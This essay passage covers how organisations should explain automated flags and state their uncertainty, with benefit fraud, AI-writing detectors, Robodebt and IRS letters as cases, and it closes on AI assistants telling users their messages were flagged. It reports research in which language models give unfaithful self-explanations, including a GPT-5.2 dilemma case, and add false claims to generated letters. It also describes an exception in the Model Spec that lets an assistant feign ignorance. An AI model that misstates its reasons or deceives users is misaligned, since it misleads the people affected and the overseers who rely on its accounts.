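The model in the 38-mark example was deliberately crude. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. A lender should not use such a model, but its poor accuracy does not show that this applicant would have repaid.

The same argument applies to a benefit flag. Suppose Joan learns that the system would not have flagged her if she had confirmed her address one day later. That one day has no bearing on where she lives, but perhaps the agency should have checked her claim either way.

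### Three kinds of evidence that can reverse a flag

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by the deployer's own standards, can justify reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data, and overlooked facts.

Equally good models can disagree because developers make arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose Joan's agency trains 100 models in the same way, all about equally accurate, and 65 of them flag her. If the facts on her file justify a flag, 35 models are wrong about her. If they don't, 65 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong:

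chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that flag her, share that do not)

"Wrong" here means wrong about what the recorded facts justify, assuming they are accurate. The figure is a good reason for a person to look at Joan's claim, but it seems too weak to reverse the flag automatically when most of the models support the flag. Agreement among all 100 models would not be very reassuring either, because they would all use the same incomplete airline data. This evidence is also expensive to produce, and Joan cannot obtain it herself.

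A case based on wrong data is much simpler. Once the agency records her return journey, her score falls from 74 to 30, below the threshold of 60. She can win without disputing the model, but only if she knows what the agency recorded.

Freiesleben and colleagues address overlooked facts, such as Joan's payslips, by appealing to the principle that people should judge on all the available evidence. They prove that if the probabilities are accurate, using more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions. But the agency's model has no input for payslips, so an official has to weigh them.

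A rough calculation can help. In Joan's score band, 14% of flagged claimants have moved abroad. Suppose that 60% of those who still live in the country can produce recent payslips from a local employer, compared with 3% of those who have left. The chance that Joan has moved, given her payslips, is then

(0.14 × 0.03) ÷ [(0.14 × 0.03) + (0.86 × 0.60)] = 0.8%

If 95% of flags in her band were right, the same payslips would reduce the chance that hers was right only to about 49%, and the official would need more evidence. An agency that has not measured its precision cannot tell whether the payslips are enough.

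### When a counterfactual can start a review

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for an explanation, which need only provide enough evidence to start a review. By that standard, the applicant who was 38 marks short might deserve a review, but not automatic approval.

They find counterfactuals most useful for exposing discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, he has a strong complaint, even if an extra year's experience would also have got him one. The argument about errors "somewhere nearby" does not defeat this complaint, because the applicant objects to what the model used, whether or not its prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside. Joan could ask whether the system would have flagged her if she had been born in Britain. If not, the agency should review her case even if she has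 lost her ferry receipt.

A counterfactual can also help someone see why a general pattern does not fit them. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The model would have given a different result if he ate meat, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and has to avoid too much iron. The counterfactual would help him argue that the prediction is wrong for him, but only if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

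The main obstacle is finding the right counterfactual. An applicant's result might stay the same if they were white or if they were a man, but change if they were both. Three such characteristics give 7 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. A deployer that chooses which results to disclose can also leave out the embarrassing ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker. The limit is necessary because a large number of answers could reveal how the model works or expose other people's data. This would be worth the effort for a lost job or a long suspension of benefits, but it is too elaborate for an ordinary flag that one receipt could settle.

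### State the record before describing the model

The two papers disagree about how much counterfactuals can achieve, but both recommend showing people the data. So a good rule for deployers is to state the record the flag is based on before explaining the model. Joan's letter should begin its reasons with "We have a departure on 3 March and no return." She can check that sentence without understanding the software, and it doesn't depend on a baseline. "Travel indicators added 32 points to your risk score" may be an accurate description of the model, but it gives her nothing to correct.

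If a fact is the result of a calculation, the letter should include the figures used. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, a mortgage applicant whose bank refuses her because her debts are too high for her income. The cause could be a clerical error, an outdated salary or the wrong formula. She can find any of these if the bank tells her what debts and income it used and how it combined them, but not if it gives her only her debt-to-income ratio.

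When many facts contributed, the deployer should include every record that would have changed the result on its own if it had been different. A return flight would have lowered Joan's score to 30 and a recently confirmed address would have lowered it to 40, so her letter should mention both. Listing only the top reason would have left out the address. If no single correction would change the result, the deployer can list the largest contributors and offer the full record on request.

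This rule does not help with a model that gives too much weight to an accurate record. Joan cannot tell from her letter whether a missing flight should count for 32 points or 5. The agency has to find that out by measuring how often such flags are right.

### When a language model writes the reasons

Some deployers use a language model to turn another system's output into a readable explanation. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models on this task, using 100 people with unfavourable results from each of four datasets on credit, education and employment. The models received each person's profile and top three SHAP values. Some of the explanations contained plausible but false statements. If a letter wrongly gave a favourable fact as a reason for refusal, for example, the recipient could waste weeks disputing something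 that had helped her.

The errors were more common in some social groups because people in those groups more often had recorded values that tended to mislead the language models. When the prompt disclosed characteristics such as sex or race, the models also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Using a more faithful model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the characteristics removed most of the differences in coverage and tone. A deployer should do both, since a model can write a letter about a missing flight without being given the claimant's race.

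Explanations are harder to check when the language model made the judgement itself, because there is no table of contributions to compare them with. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease, and then to say what change would have reversed each prediction. The suggested changes usually worked but were far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested one that was too small. For income, the share of suggestions that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. These models are now old, but the more capable of the seven did not do clearly better.

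There is also evidence in favour of self-explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. They measured the share of the possible improvement that it delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models' explanations of their own behavior reduced observers' prediction errors by between 11% and 37%. With a 30% reduction, an observer who was right 80% of the time would be right 86% of the time. Explanations from the model itself helped more than explanations from other models. But 5–15% of the models' own explanations were so misleading that all five observers, which were also language models, predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather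 than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

These results suggest that a self-explanation can give an investigator a useful lead, but isn't reliable enough to send to a flagged person as the reason. Staff also can't judge its reliability by how sensible it sounds. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it. Larger models succeeded more often. When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence first, the edits became smaller and matched human reasoning better, but were less likely to change the classification.

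A deployer can test a stated reason by removing that fact from the case and running the model again in a new session. If the model still flags the case, the fact was not decisive, although it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so staff should repeat the test several times. The paper adds that asking for an explanation may influence the decision, so staff should run the model under the same conditions each time.

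### Keeping the text to logged facts

Whichever system makes the decision, the deployer can log the facts behind it and reject any text that goes beyond them. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, describes a program that does this for credit card recommendations. The language model has to list the evidence, names and numbers that support each claim it writes. The program then checks that:

- the cited evidence exists in the log
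- the names are on an approved list
- the numbers match the log exactly
- the evidence is of the right type for the claim

The program returns failed claims to the language model for one correction and deletes any that fail again. Before correction, it rejected 80% of the claims by GPT-4o-mini and 48% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of the rejected claims were not false. The program treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers, and nearly all of Sonnet's failed claims cited the wrong type of evidence. After correction, 28% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 54% of Sonnet's passed.

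The program's main limitation is that it checks only what the language model lists, so it would miss a false date that appears in a sentence but not on the list. The remedy is to check the finished text as well. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) requires every number in the text to come from the logged calculation, and the contributions to add up to the stated result. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from a draft, compares them with the original SHAP table and sends any mistakes back for correction. That comparison would catch a favourable fact presented as a reason for refusal.

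For Joan's letter, the log might contain her departure date, the lack of a return flight, the source of both records and the date she last confirmed her address. The program should reject any other date or place. It should also reject "you moved abroad" unless the log contains a finding by a named official, because a language model can easily state a suspicion as a fact even when it gets every number right.

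Deleting claims that fail the check can also remove the facts a person needs. If the program deleted the sentence about the missing flight, the rest of the letter could be accurate but useless to Joan. The deployer should therefore require certain facts in the letter and send it to a member of staff if any are missing. For common types of flag, fixed sentences with blanks for the date and source are cheaper and leave much less room for invention. But checking a letter against the log cannot detect an error in the log itself, so Joan would still read that the agency has no record of her return, even if the letter matched the log exactly.

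## Writing the notice and stating its uncertainty

A letter to Joan can mislead her about how strong the suspicion is even if every date in it is correct. In her score band, only 14% of flags are right. The agency can express that figure in several ways, and readers understand some of them much better than others.

### Four ways to express doubt

| Format | What Joan would read | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
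| Raw score | "Your risk score is 74 out of 100." | It looks like a 74% chance |
| Word | "It is unlikely that you have moved abroad, but we need to check." | People disagree about what the word means |
| Percentage | "There is a 14% chance that you have moved abroad." | It does not say 14% of what |
| Count | "Of every 100 people who get this letter, about 86 turn out to be entitled." | It takes more words |

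The raw score is the worst choice because Joan would probably read 74 out of 100 as a 74% chance that she has moved, which is more than five times the actual chance.

Describing uncertainty in words is safer than using numbers, but vague. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 people to estimate the probabilities expressed in sentences from the UN climate panel, which uses "very likely" for chances above 90%. Readers' estimates for that phrase were typically much lower, even when they could look up the panel's definitions. They were closer when the number appeared beside the words. A later study in 24 countries found similar results.

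A percentage is precise, but readers may not know what it is a percentage of. When Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain meant, many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Joan might similarly wonder whether 14% describes her, her file or the software.

Counts have the best reputation, partly because of experiments in which people had to work out what a positive medical test meant. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 4% of people got the answer right when given percentages, and 24% when given counts. But the agency would do that calculation for Joan, and counts may have no advantage when people only have to read the result. In a trial with nearly 3,000 American adults, Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz found that people understood the effects of a drug slightly better from percentages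 than from counts. The stronger reason to use a count in a notice is that the writer has to name the group being counted, which here is "people who get this letter".

The figure in the letter should describe the people who receive it. Suppose payroll records clear 26 of every 100 people in Joan's band before letters go out. Of the 74 who get letters, 60 are entitled, which is 81 in 100 instead of 86. The agency should also round the figure, since a sample of 200 cases leaves a margin of about five points. It should use "of every 100" in all its letters, because changing the base can mislead readers. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 of 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

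Medical screening has the same problem of alarming many healthy people to find a few who are ill. England's breast screening leaflet uses counts: about 4 in 100 women are called back for more tests, and about 1 of those 4 has cancer. A woman who has read this before her recall letter arrives knows that most recalls are false alarms. However, in a US trial published in 2004, Mary Barton and colleagues found that women with false alarms were less anxious if a radiologist had read their scans immediately, while educational materials did not reduce anxiety. A deployer with a limited budget may help people more by speeding up its checks of flags than by rewording its letters.

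### Why a detector's score is not the chance of guilt

Many universities have used AI-writing detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor who pastes a student's essay into a detector and sees "98% AI-generated". The number might be the chance that AI wrote the essay, the share of sentences that look AI-written, or just a score converted to a scale of 100. Schnell expects most readers to assume the first, though he does not test this.

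The chance that a flag is right depends on the share of essays that are AI-written as well as on the detector's error rates, so knowing the error rates is not enough to calculate it. If a detector flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones, a flag is right 16% of the time when 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% of the time when half are. An instructor could see the same result on screen in both cases.

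Better software can't remove all the doubt. When human and AI-written essays are equally common, the lowest average error rate any detector can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation, measures how far the two kinds of writing differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). As long as a person could have written the same words, the words alone can't prove that she didn't.

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, conclude that an AI detector's score can never show that misconduct is more likely than not, which is the standard of proof many universities use. Their example is a detector that catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Nobody knows what share of papers are AI-written. If it is 1%, 47.6% of the detector's flags are correct, and if it is 10%, 90.9% are.

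That conclusion is too strong, because with those error rates a flag is more likely right than wrong once about 1.1% of papers are AI-written, and the real share is almost certainly higher. Turnitin, a detector company, reported that 10% of recent Australian submissions contained more than 80% AI-written text (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). This figure comes from the company's own system, and some of the AI use was probably allowed. The better objections are that the 1% error rate may not apply to this student's kind of writing, and that using AI is not always cheating.

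### How often detectors are wrong

Error rates depend heavily on the detector and the text. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors have done far better on purely human writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested two on applications submitted to an American master's programme before ChatGPT was in use. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants and Pangram 0.3%, with no sign that international applicants fared worse.

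Those flags were all wrong, because applicants could hardly have used AI at the time. In 2025 the same GPTZero test flagged 56% of applicants. If its error rate is still 0.8%, at most 1.4% of the flagged applicants were wrongly flagged (0.8 ÷ 56). But the researchers counted only the detector's most confident results. When they also counted essays labelled "mixed" and accepted lower confidence, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

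A result of zero errors needs care too. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram misjudged none of 200 human-written texts, but a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would also make no errors in about one of every 20 such tests.

Detectors are more likely to flag a person's writing after a language model has polished it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model improve the prose of 642 research abstracts. Two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, had flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions of those abstracts and GPTZero 38%. The researchers then put the polished abstracts, along with AI-written texts, through a program that disguises AI writing, and the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them.

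When students disguise AI writing, a detector misses most of it but still flags honest students by mistake, so a smaller share of its flags are correct. In Bassett and colleagues' example, where 10% of papers are AI-written, a drop in the catch rate from 90% to 4% would reduce the share of correct flags from 91% to 31%.

### What universities tell the students they accuse

Washington State University cancelled its Turnitin AI detector in February 2026. In a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) estimates that a 1% error rate meant nearly 1,485 false flags in one term. That is slightly too high, because it assumes that students wrote all 148,547 assessments without AI. The university's hearings over AI use are more informative. From 2023 to 2025, a third of them cleared the student because the detector was the only evidence. Only instructors could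 see the detector's report.

In 2024, Australian Catholic University sent a nursing student an email titled "Academic Integrity Concern" and asked her to explain what might have caused the concern. Bergin reports that the university took six months to clear her, and that her transcript read "results withheld" during that time (*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, 2025). She believes this kept her from getting a graduate job. The university says it dismissed about a quarter of that year's misconduct referrals.

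The student union UMSU reports that a University of Melbourne student had a five-minute hearing where the only question was whether there was any reason the writing might have looked AI-generated. An innocent student can't be expected to know why her writing looked AI-generated, but she could explain how she chose her sources or show her drafts. Bassett and colleagues add that penalising her for having no drafts is unfair if nobody told her to keep them.

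Adelphi University in New York presented an automated flag as a finding of responsibility. A professor reported Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, after Turnitin gave his essay a score of 100%. The university's notice told Newby that the professor had "found you responsible". The professor, who had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, emailed him that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding. The judge held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, and that the university had ignored two other detectors that cleared the essay. She did not decide how reliable detectors are.

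A fairer first message would be: "A program marked most of your essay as similar to AI-written text. It sometimes marks work that students wrote themselves, and it can't show who wrote yours. We have not reached a conclusion. Please come and talk us through how you wrote it, and bring any notes or drafts you have."

### When precision is unknown or differs between groups

An organisation that has not measured its system's precision should say so in the notice, with wording such as "This is a new check, and we do not yet know how often it is wrong." A vague claim such as "our system is highly accurate" is worse than saying nothing, because a system can be 98% accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The organisation should also send fewer letters until it has investigated a sample, and should not suspend anything because of the flag.

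If a sample left some cases unresolved, the letter can give the cautious end of the range. In the earlier example of 400 investigated cases, between 60% and 75% of the flagged people were innocent, so an agency could write "at least 60 of every 100 people who get this letter turn out to be entitled".

A single average precision is misleading when precision differs between groups. In HMRC's first rollout, flags were right far less often in Northern Ireland than overall. HMRC could have written, "Our travel records often miss journeys through Ireland, and about 90 of every 100 people in Northern Ireland who get this letter are entitled."

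This works for differences in how people travel or how the system collects its records. The agency should not write, "We are often wrong about people from your country," because that would tell the recipient that it sorts people by nationality and has not fixed the problem. It should correct the filter or require more evidence before it writes to anyone in that group. The same applies to a detector that is less reliable for some subjects. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts. These are not error rates, since some authors may have used AI, but a university should find out why the figures differ before it sends both departments the same letter.

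When most flags are right, saying how many are right can intimidate people who were flagged by mistake. If they read that 95 of 100 recipients were not entitled, they may assume that nobody will believe them. The letter can instead say how many recipients are entitled: "About 5 of every 100 people who get this letter are entitled, and we will read whatever you send us."

### Whether candour backfires

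One objection is that people will ignore a letter that says it is probably mistaken. Joan might reasonably think that if 86 of 100 recipients are entitled, the agency will sort it out without her. No published trial appears to have tested whether adding such a statement to a fraud letter changes how many people reply, so the objection could be right.

The nearest evidence comes from five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range around a statistic reduced trust in it only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) quotes Turnitin's advice that instructors who do not acknowledge possible false positives will have more confrontational conversations with students. This is a company's opinion, but it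 runs against the company's interest in making its product look reliable.

Another objection is that candour encourages offenders. A claimant who really has moved abroad may bluff after learning that most flagged people are innocent. Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) tested something similar with Danish taxpayers. They sent some a letter saying that the tax authority would certainly audit them, and others a letter saying that it would audit half of their group. Both letters led people to report more income, but the letter announcing a certain audit had a larger effect.

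So a weaker threat probably deters less. But that experiment varied the chance of being checked, and an honest fraud notice does not have to reduce that chance. It can state both that the flag is often wrong and that someone will check every case. If the notice says "We will ask everyone who gets this letter for evidence," a dishonest claimant gains little from knowing how often the flag is wrong.

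An agency could test whether the count reduces replies by sending half its recipients a version without it. If about half of recipients normally reply, the agency would need about 4,400 letters in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points. The agency with 28,800 flags could do that in one round. The test should compare replies from people who turn out to be entitled, since they are the people the agency most needs to reach. If the count did reduce replies, sending a reminder would be better than concealing the error rate.

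### What trials of letters have found

Simpler letters can make people much more likely to respond when they have something to gain. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) worked with the IRS on an experiment with 35,050 people who seemed eligible for a tax credit but had not claimed it after one notice. The IRS sent them randomly varied second notices. About 14% of people claimed after a dense notice much like the first, and 23% after a simplified one. Displaying the possible amount prominently raised this to 31%. Messages meant to reduce stigma did not help.

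People who owe money respond less strongly. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues (2017) ran a trial with more than 100,000 British taxpayers. The most effective sentence told them that nine in ten people paid on time and that they were in the small minority who had not. It raised payment within 23 days by about five percentage points. That sentence would be a poor model for a fraud notice because those taxpayers owed the tax, whereas telling Joan that most people report their moves honestly would imply that she had not.

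New York's court summonses are a closer parallel, because the recipients are accused of something and failing to respond has consequences. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) studied a redesigned form that prominently displayed the court date and the consequences of missing it. Missed appearances fell by 13%. In a separate randomised trial, text message reminders reduced them by 21%.

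Deployers should expect smaller gains than the famous examples suggest. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared published academic trials of such changes with all the trials run by two large US "nudge units", which covered 23 million people. The average improvement was 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the units' trials. Even 1.4 points is worth having when a change costs almost nothing, but it will not make up for a process that stops people's money first.

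### How Robodebt's letters shifted the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, tried to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which produced inaccurate results. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over fortnights, much as MiDAS spread quarterly income over weeks.

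Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked at a person's file and could ask employers for information to determine whether the person owed a debt. Under the scheme, according to the Commission's text on Self-Employed Australia's website, people received an income figure and a period of work that might be wrong. If they did not provide details to contradict this information, the department automatically raised a debt, potentially with a 10% penalty.

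The letters did not give people what they needed to do this. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, and for some periods had no contact number. They told people to check the tax office's information and submit payslips and bank statements online. Someone who checked her total for the year would often have found it correct. If she confirmed it without knowing about the averaging, she could have been agreeing to a debt she did not owe.

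The Robodebt scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to find payslips from jobs they had left five years earlier. A lawyer quoted in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* points out that many disadvantaged people will be unable to disprove a government claim, which compounds their disadvantage. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the Commission's conclusion that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

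Better wording would not have made the scheme lawful, but an honest letter would have exposed its main flaw: "Tax records show that you earned $26,000 in 2014–15, but not which weeks you worked. If you worked for only part of the year, you may owe us nothing." An official who had to write that would have found it hard to then demand money.

### The IRS's identity letter 5071C

Letter 5071C asks taxpayers to confirm that they filed a return the IRS has stopped. The Taxpayer Advocacy Panel, a group of volunteers that advises the IRS, went through it line by line. The Taxpayer Advocacy Panel's *LTR 5071C or LTR 6331C Potential Identity Theft During Original Processing* made these criticisms, among others:

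- The opening reports that the IRS has received a return in the taxpayer's name, but does not explain why it is writing.
- "We can't process your return until we hear from you" suggests that the taxpayer has to call, when she has to complete an online check.
- Most people, the letter says, verified their return "within a few days", which let the IRS process it "immediately". A later passage warns that a refund may take nine weeks.
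- People who cannot go online need a telephone number.

The IRS adopted none of the recommendations, explaining that the letter would be obsolete for 2024, but the Taxpayer Advocacy Panel was still reviewing a version of it in 2025. The panel's *5071C ID Theft and related docs* (2025) shows that this version did have a telephone line, and that the IRS again rejected every suggestion, including one to state the line's opening hours more clearly. The IRS had accepted most of the same criticisms of two related letters, according to the panel's *LTR4883C & 6330C*, so the criticisms were evidently reasonable.

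Some of the panel's changes would not have helped much. It wanted the opening to say that the IRS had selected the return for the "Taxpayer Protection Program", which does not explain why the return was selected. It also suggested deleting the warning that the taxpayer "may be a victim of identity theft", because this might not be true of everyone. But the IRS sends the letter because of that possibility, so it would be better to keep the warning and add that about half of the returns the filters select are genuine.

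The most serious omission is what happens if the taxpayer doesn't reply. The IRS then presumes that a thief filed the return, but "We can't process your return until we hear from you" sounds like only a delay. A taxpayer deciding whether to spend another hour on hold should know about this presumption.

### A bad notice and a repaired one

Here is an invented letter to Joan that combines several of these faults:

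> Our records indicate that you have left the country. Your claim has been assigned a fraud risk score of 74/100 and payment has been suspended. You are required to furnish satisfactory evidence of continuous residence without delay. Failure to comply may result in termination of entitlement and recovery action. Further information is available on our website.

This version assumes that the agency asks before it suspends anything:

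> Dear Joan Petrie,
>
> **Please show us by 17 July that you still live here. We are still paying you.**
>
> A computer check of airline passenger lists found a flight out in your name on 3 March and no flight back. The check did not cover ferries, trains or land borders. It has also been two years since you last confirmed your address.
>
> We do not know whether you have moved abroad, and we have not decided that you did anything wrong. Of every 100 people who get this letter, about 85 turn out to be entitled to their benefit and about 15 do not. We check every case.
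>
> Please send us **one** of these:
>
> - a ticket or receipt for your journey home
> - a payslip since April from a job here
>
> If you have neither, call us and we will find another way.
>
> We will keep paying you while we check. If we find that you were not entitled, you may have to pay some of this money back. You can ask us to pause your payments if that worries you.
>
> If we do not hear from you by 17 July, we will phone you and write again. If we still cannot reach you by 14 August, we will pause your payments until we reach you. We will not treat silence as proof that you have moved or been dishonest.
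>
> To speak to a person, call us free on 0808 157 0123 from 8am to 6pm on weekdays. Tell us if you need more time or an interpreter.
>
> To check that this letter is real, sign in to your benefit account or call the number on an older letter from us. We will never ask for your password or PIN.

| Subject | What changed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency noticed | "You have left the country" became a dated flight and a missing return | Joan can check the records, and can see that her ferry explains the gap |
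| What it does not know | The letter now separates the records from the conclusion | Nobody has made a finding |
| How often such flags are wrong | A count replaced the score | 74 out of 100 looked like a 74% chance |
| What happens meanwhile | Payments continue, with a warning about repayment | She can budget, and can choose to pause them |
| What would settle it | One receipt or payslip replaced "satisfactory evidence" | She knows when she has done enough |
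| Deadline | A date replaced "without delay" | She can plan, and can ask for longer |
| How to reach a person | A free number with opening hours replaced a website | Some people cannot go online or need to explain something unusual |
| What silence will mean | Two dated steps replaced a vague threat of "termination of entitlement and recovery action" | She knows the cost of not replying, and staff can't record silence as fraud |

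Asking for one item is reasonable given the agency's own figures. In Joan's band, the chance that she has moved is 14%, and a recent payslip reduces it to about 0.8%. A doctor's letter and six bank statements would add little. In a band where 95% of flags were right, the agency would have to ask for more.

The repaired letter is about four times as long as the bad one, which is a drawback, so the line in bold has to be enough for someone who reads no further. The agency should leave out general advice, statutory references and anything else that does not help Joan answer, or put it on a separate page.

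### Reading level, translation and proof that the letter is real

Readability formulas give a quick check on wording. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"Failure to supply the requested documentation may result in termination of entitlement" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 15.6, which is university level. "If you do not reply, we may stop your money" scores 2.5. But the formula measures only the length of words and sentences. "We have no record of your return" scores about 2.3, yet it misled families in Belfast whom HMRC had flagged. Staff should therefore also show a draft to perhaps ten claimants and ask each one what the agency thinks, what they would do next and what would happen if they did nothing. If several think the agency has already decided against them, the letter needs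 rewriting.

Translation needs similar care, because a translator can easily turn "we are checking" into "we are investigating you". Counts and dates are easier to translate than words such as "likely". If the agency knows which language someone speaks, it should send the whole letter in that language with the English version. Otherwise, the first page should offer an interpreter in the languages most common among the agency's claimants. A fluent speaker should check any machine translation, especially the sentences about what the agency has not decided and what will happen if the person does not reply.

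An unexpected letter that mentions fraud and asks for personal documents looks like a scam, and a careful person may throw it away. A logo doesn't prove the letter is real, since anyone can copy one, and neither does a QR code, which the Taxpayer Advocacy Panel recommended for Letter 5071C to save space. The recipient needs a way to check the letter without relying on it, such as an account where the same message appears or a phone number she already has. Staff who answer that number must be able to see the letter, or they may tell her it is fake.

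An agency can write a notice in short, plain sentences and still print it on its ordinary headed paper. In *The Formality Effect* (2024), Elizabeth Linos and colleagues found in several field experiments that people responded more often to formal government letters than to friendlier, more colourful ones, apparently because the formal ones seemed more credible. If the agency also sends a text message, it should tell Joan to expect a letter or to sign in to her account as usual. The text should not contain a link, because thieves send texts with links.

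## Telling users that their messages were flagged

Joan can clear herself with a ferry receipt, but a user whose message to an AI assistant looks dangerous seldom has a document that proves what she meant. She also may not know what stopped her. The assistant may have declined her request, or a classifier (a separate program that sorts messages into categories) may have blocked the answer or sent the request to another model. The company may also have restricted her account.

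### What the assistant, the classifier and the company can each tell her

The assistant sees the conversation but usually can't see whether a classifier has flagged the account or whether staff will read the messages. The Model Spec (OpenAI, October 2025 version) describes how OpenAI's models should behave. It leaves monitoring and some blocking to other systems, partly because the model often lacks the context to judge misuse.

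| Who acted | What the user can truthfully be told | What the message should not claim |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | "I haven't given the steps, because this looks like a request to get into someone else's account. I may have misread it." | That the company has reported her, or that it won't |
| A classifier, through a fixed message | "An automatic filter stopped this answer. It sometimes stops harmless requests." | That she broke a rule |
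| The company | "We suspended your account on 4 May because of two messages you sent on 3 May. A member of staff has read them." | That staff reviewed the case, if they only approved the flag |

If a user asks the assistant whether the company has reported her, the truthful answer is usually "I can't see that, but you can ask here", with a link. Telling her "Don't worry, nobody has flagged you" would be guessing.

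People who use an assistant through another company's app may not be told that their messages were flagged. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, warns such companies when violations across their whole account pass a threshold, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. The company behind a homework app with 10,000 pupils could get a warning because of five of them, and only that company could tell the five.

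### What the developers commit to

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the "red-line principles" unchanged. One of those principles promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules and reasons behind the models' behaviour.

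Under the 2025 version, if a user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids an answer, the assistant should normally assume good intentions and help. It may never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should calculate it without asking whether the person plans to build one, but should refuse if the person has already said so. This rule is sensible because asking would make honest users feel accused without catching dishonest ones, who would lie.

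The assistant also must not quietly follow an instruction in a way that misleads the user, unless the instruction is explicitly confidential. If a developer allows only metric units and the user asks for a distance in miles, the assistant should say that it can't use miles, then give the distance in kilometres.

There is an exception when even a refusal would confirm dangerous information. The assistant may then answer as if it did not know. OpenAI prefers an open refusal and expects this case to arise very rarely, mostly when someone is trying to trick the model. But if the assistant tells a chemist that it knows of no use for an unfamiliar procedure, the chemist might take that as reassurance. Another of OpenAI's examples suggests a safer approach, in which the assistant refuses every question about its confidential instructions, so that refusing a particular one reveals nothing. It could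 treat some hazardous subjects the same way.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that the Spec describes intended behaviour and that OpenAI acknowledges its working models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

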